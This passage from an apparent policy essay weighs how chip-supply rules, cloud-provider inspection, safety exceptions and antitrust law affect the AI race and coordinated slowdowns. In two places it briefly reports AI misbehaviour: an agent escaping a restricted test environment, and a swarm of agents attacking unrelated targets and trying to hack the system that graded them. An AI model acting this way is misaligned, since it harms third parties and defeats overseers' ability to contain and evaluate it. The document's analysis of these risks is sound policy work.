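or at total safety if that number is above 1. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, two teams settle at a *z* of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams settle at 0.2, and the risk is 80%.

The answer depends heavily on *µ*. When *µ* is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in capability. When *µ* is 10, capability can matter ten times as much as precautions. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows the risk of disaster when *e* is 1.

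| What teams know | *µ* = 1, two teams | *µ* = 1, five teams | *µ* = 10, two teams | *µ* = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is the middle row at *µ* = 10, because only weak teams cut corners on safety there, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

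Equal access to computing power could add contenders, but one more makes little difference in a crowded field. In the simplest version, with *µ* and *e* at 1, a sixth team raises the risk of disaster from 80% to 83%. Equal access could raise the risk more by bringing the contenders closer together. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With *e* at 1, shrinking that lead from 0.6 to 0.2 raises the risk the leader accepts from 40% to 80%.

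Taking chips from a supplier's own team narrows the gap only if that team is ahead. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race. If so, a rule that gave Anthropic more of Google's TPUs would widen its lead, which the model predicts would make the race safer.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) complicates the result further with a model in which developers divide their spending between safety and performance, and the price of computing power varies. A large enough subsidy to a single developer could make disaster very unlikely. DeepMind's first claim on Google's chips works somewhat like such a subsidy, which is an argument for leaving it alone. But in the model, subsidising a developer that was only a little more safety-conscious than its rivals often made the race more dangerous.

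*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) found that when a developer can win the race quickly, those that ignore safety tend to win at society's expense. In longer races, forcing everyone to be careful does more harm than good under some conditions. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points to pressures toward safety that a pure race leaves out, including customers who want safe products and courts that make companies pay for harm.

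*Racing to the Precipice* also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but in practice any widely used model might. If five laboratories each had an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one would be almost 10%, even if none of them was racing.

These are reasons to worry about adding developers, but concentrating computing power in a few companies has not prevented a race so far. In July 2026, when integrated suppliers already controlled most of the computing power, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

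Concentration has risks too. If two companies controlled all the frontier models, one bad decision would affect far more users, and governments would find it harder to shut down a faulty model that everyone relied on. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". The EU's antitrust chief also says competition reduces AI's risks, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

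Competition can also spread good safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practices. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for a leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's strategy also pushes rivals to race on capability, which is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

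The models give good reasons to expect that the number of developers and the gaps between them matter for safety, but they don't cover how a particular rule for dividing chips would change either one.

### Delaying a model when the supplier is a rival

A laboratory that rents chips from its competitors might not dare to hold back a model or keep a safeguard that drives customers away. For example, if it paused training for six weeks to fix a security problem and stopped using 20,000 chips that it rents without a long contract, the supplier could give those chips to its own team. The laboratory would then have to join the queue again before it could resume training, so it might decide not to pause.

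No public case shows a supplier forcing a laboratory to hurry or punishing it for waiting. Two cases suggest that laboratories can slow down. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that would let a thief run it. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones.

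Both companies rented from competitors and were still able to wait. But they are two of the largest buyers of computing power in the world, so their example is weak evidence about a start-up with one supplier. They also delayed training or testing, and a supplier might push harder against delaying the release of a finished product that it hopes to resell.

If Anthropic released a model two months late, Gemini could win some of the customers who did not want to wait, so Google would have little reason to object as a competitor. But Google would lose money as a shareholder in Anthropic and a reseller of Claude. Google is therefore more likely to press for a quick release because of its investment than because of its rivalry with Anthropic.

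Long contracts create a similar pressure whoever the supplier is. If all the chips sat idle for six weeks, Anthropic would still owe SpaceX more than $4 billion at the full rent it expects to pay, though in practice it could use most of them to serve customers. Revenue targets like those Google can attach to its funding of Anthropic add to the pressure, because a laboratory that postpones a product could lose the funding as well as the sales.

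Separation would stop a supplier from giving a paused laboratory's chips to its own model. A non-discrimination rule could partly prevent this too, by requiring suppliers to hold a paused customer's place in the queue on the same terms for everyone. Separation would not remove the pressure to pay rent or meet a lender's targets, because an independent cloud company would also want its rent and an independent lender could set the same targets.

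Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not slow down unless its rivals did too, and that it expected to lose to them if it didn't use AI to build better AI. The delay a month later suggests that it will sometimes wait even when its rivals don't, but for weeks rather than years. Fear of falling behind other developers probably limits such delays more than fear of a supplier does.

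### Cloud companies as inspectors

Training a frontier model takes so many chips that the company renting them out will almost certainly notice. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) propose that governments use this visibility to oversee AI. Cloud companies would secure AI systems against theft, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce the rules.

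A cloud company would first check who the customer was, much as a bank does before opening an account. It would then work out from the pattern of use whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions. A training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data, while demand from users rises and falls during the day. Finally, the company would add up how much computing the job had used. It could do much of this with information it already has, without reading the customer's data or code.

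Suppose a government wanted to know about any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If a laboratory rented 50,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and ran them at 40% of full speed, it would cross that threshold after about 58 days. The cloud company could make this calculation from its own records and report the run before it finished.

A 2023 executive order by President Biden used the same threshold and told officials to require American cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A laboratory could stay below a threshold by splitting its work between several clouds, though moving data between distant sites would slow training. Someone would have to combine the cloud companies' records to detect this, and it should not be one of those companies.

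That problem is worse when the supplier has a model of its own. Google, which can already infer some of Anthropic's plans from its orders, would have an official reason to study how Anthropic trains Claude. It could also report Anthropic's runs promptly while being lenient about DeepMind's. Functional separation would help with the first danger, because the staff who checked customers could report directly to the government and not to anyone who worked on Gemini. A regulator would have to inspect the supplier's own training too to deal with the second. Heim and colleagues include regulation of the cloud companies themselves in the scheme.

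Complete separation would remove the rivalry, but a strict cloud company could still lose customers to a lax one, and an independent cloud company would have no other business to fall back on. Cloud companies would therefore need a legal duty to report.

### A safety exception that suppliers can't abuse

Inspection matters most when someone can act on the findings. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. If agents did this from a rented data centre, its owner should be able to stop them within minutes.

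A strict duty to serve could make a computing provider hesitate to refuse a dangerous customer. The Vanderbilt neutrality proposal would allow refusal for unlawful activity or for misuse that creates security risks, which would probably cover an attack in progress. It would less clearly cover a laboratory that planned to train a dangerous model with poor protection against theft, since that might break no law. The provider might keep serving the laboratory to avoid a lawsuit.

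A vague exception, by contrast, could let a provider cut off a competitor and claim safety as the reason. Musk wrote that SpaceX could take back its chips from a company whose AI harmed humanity, but he published no test for deciding when that had happened. With such a clause, SpaceX could cut off Claude in the week a competing Grok model came out, and Anthropic would struggle to prove that safety was not the reason.

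An exception that avoided both problems would need at least these parts:

- **Published criteria.** The supplier could refuse service only for reasons written down in advance that an outsider can check. Examples are agents attacking other companies' systems, or a very large training run without the required safety tests.
- **The same test for the supplier's own models.** If Google suspended a customer whose model failed a test, it would have to suspend Gemini's training for the same failure.
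- **An independent decision.** In an emergency, the supplier could stop the dangerous job by itself for up to 72 hours. After that, only a regulator or an outside panel with no stake in either company could extend the suspension.
- **An appeal.** The laboratory could challenge the suspension within days and get its chips back if it won.

The time limits are only examples. A limit that is too short would force investigators to guess, and one that is too long would let a supplier ruin a rival's product launch before anyone reviewed the decision.

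The exception should also keep the supplier from profiting from a suspension. In the incentive test, a suspension gives the supplier the use of the freed chips (*V*) and some of the rival's customers (*aM*). Barring the supplier from using the freed chips for its own models would remove most of *V*. It would not remove *aM*, because some customers might still leave the rival while the rival's service was down.

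Compensation could deal with that, but it would have to exempt honest mistakes. Ten days of Anthropic's rent to SpaceX come to about $1 billion. If SpaceX had to repay that much whenever a suspension turned out to be unnecessary, it might let a dangerous job continue. It should pay only if the facts it had when it suspended the job did not meet the published criteria.

Suppliers would also need a way to learn those facts. The independent evaluators that Anthropic has begun to let into its offices could provide them, because they can see how a laboratory tests its models. A cloud company mostly sees how heavily its chips are used.

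### Agreements to slow down

If no developer wants to slow down alone, they could agree to slow down together. Amodei proposed this in September 2026. Under his plan, each company would give outside evaluators the access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

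Competition law makes the second step risky, because competitors that agree to hold back a better product may be acting like a cartel. Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety without breaking the law. Europe could not easily offer a similar waiver, because the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

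On 21 September, AP reported on a lawsuit that accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers (AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Publicly endorsing the same idea does not prove that companies made an agreement, since each may have decided for itself. But executives who expect such lawsuits may avoid even useful conversations.

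Senators had already tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes as broad. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", which suggests that the leading companies want to protect themselves from newcomers. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, had also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

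The suspicion is reasonable, but whether it is correct depends on what the companies agree to. If only the four leaders slowed down, smaller developers could catch up. The agreement would protect the leaders from competition if it set safety standards that only large companies could afford, or if the leaders used their meetings to discuss prices and customers.

Most of the antitrust experts who gave their views for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. One expert who wanted guidance warned against asking judges to weigh safety against competition, and cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*. In that 1978 case, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that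 a ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Companies would also have to decide what to limit. On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed a measure called perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A model that typically gives the correct next token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of about 8, and better models score lower. Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing each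 limit. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but objected to relying on this one because it misses much of what makes a model capable and laboratories could game it. A limit could also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Perplexity does not measure what a model learns at that stage.

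Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much this matters using models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, scores on a capability index rose about 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of downloadable models. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which is uncertain, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

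Sharing these figures can also increase the risk of disaster in the race model. With *µ* at 10 and two teams, the risk is 1.3% when each team knows only its own capability and 10% when both teams' capabilities are public. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement. Publishing scores might therefore speed up the race if it happens before anyone has agreed to a limit, but could help to enforce an agreement if it is part of one.

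Separation could make an agreement easier to check. At present, Google keeps the records of how many chips DeepMind uses. If DeepMind rented from a separate company, that company would bill it for every chip. If DeepMind then declared a training run of 40,000 chips for 60 days but its bills showed 70,000, an inspector would know to ask what the other 30,000 were used for. However, bills show how long chips ran, not what they ran, and reinforcement learning is hard to tell apart from ordinary use because a model generates huge numbers of answers in both. Evaluators inside the laboratory could see the difference whoever owned the chips, so separation is not essential for verification.

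It might also make developers less willing to agree. Google gains when Anthropic does well, which should slightly reduce its enmity toward Anthropic. If such shareholdings lowered enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.87 in a race between two teams, with *µ* at 1 and neither team's capability known, the risk in the race model would fall from 50% to about 43%. The real effect is probably smaller, because Anthropic owns no comparable stake in Google. A separation plan that banned shareholdings between AI companies, as Jayapal's would, could undo that benefit.

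A non-discrimination rule could make agreed limits harder to enforce. The most effective penalty might be for every cloud company to stop supplying a laboratory that breaks a limit. That could be illegal discrimination under the rule and an illegal boycott under ordinary antitrust law. Lawmakers could allow the cutoff by adding the agreed limit to the published criteria of the safety exception, provided that an independent body decided whether the laboratory had broken it.

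In the table below, "supported" means that documents or real cases back the claim, "plausible" means that only a model or an argument backs it, and "unknown" means that the arguments conflict.

| | No new rule | Non-discrimination | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race pressure | Developers already feel strong pressure not to slow down alone (supported) | Could narrow or widen the leader's advantage, depending on who leads (unknown) | The same, and less shared ownership could increase rivalry (unknown) |
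| Independence | The largest laboratories can delay training while renting from rivals (supported); small ones may not be able to (unknown) | Could protect the place in the queue of a laboratory that pauses (plausible) | Would stop a rival from taking the chips for its own model, but payments and revenue targets would remain (plausible) |
| Suppliers as a safety check | SpaceX will be able to end its contracts with Anthropic without giving a safety reason (supported) | Could block justified refusals unless it has a clear exception (plausible) | Would remove the supplier's rivalry with its customers, but not its fear of losing them (plausible) |
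| Joint restraint | Companies that discuss a slowdown risk lawsuits (supported) | Could stop cloud companies from punishing a laboratory that breaks a limit (plausible) | Would create outside records of chip use (plausible); effect on willingness to agree (unknown) |
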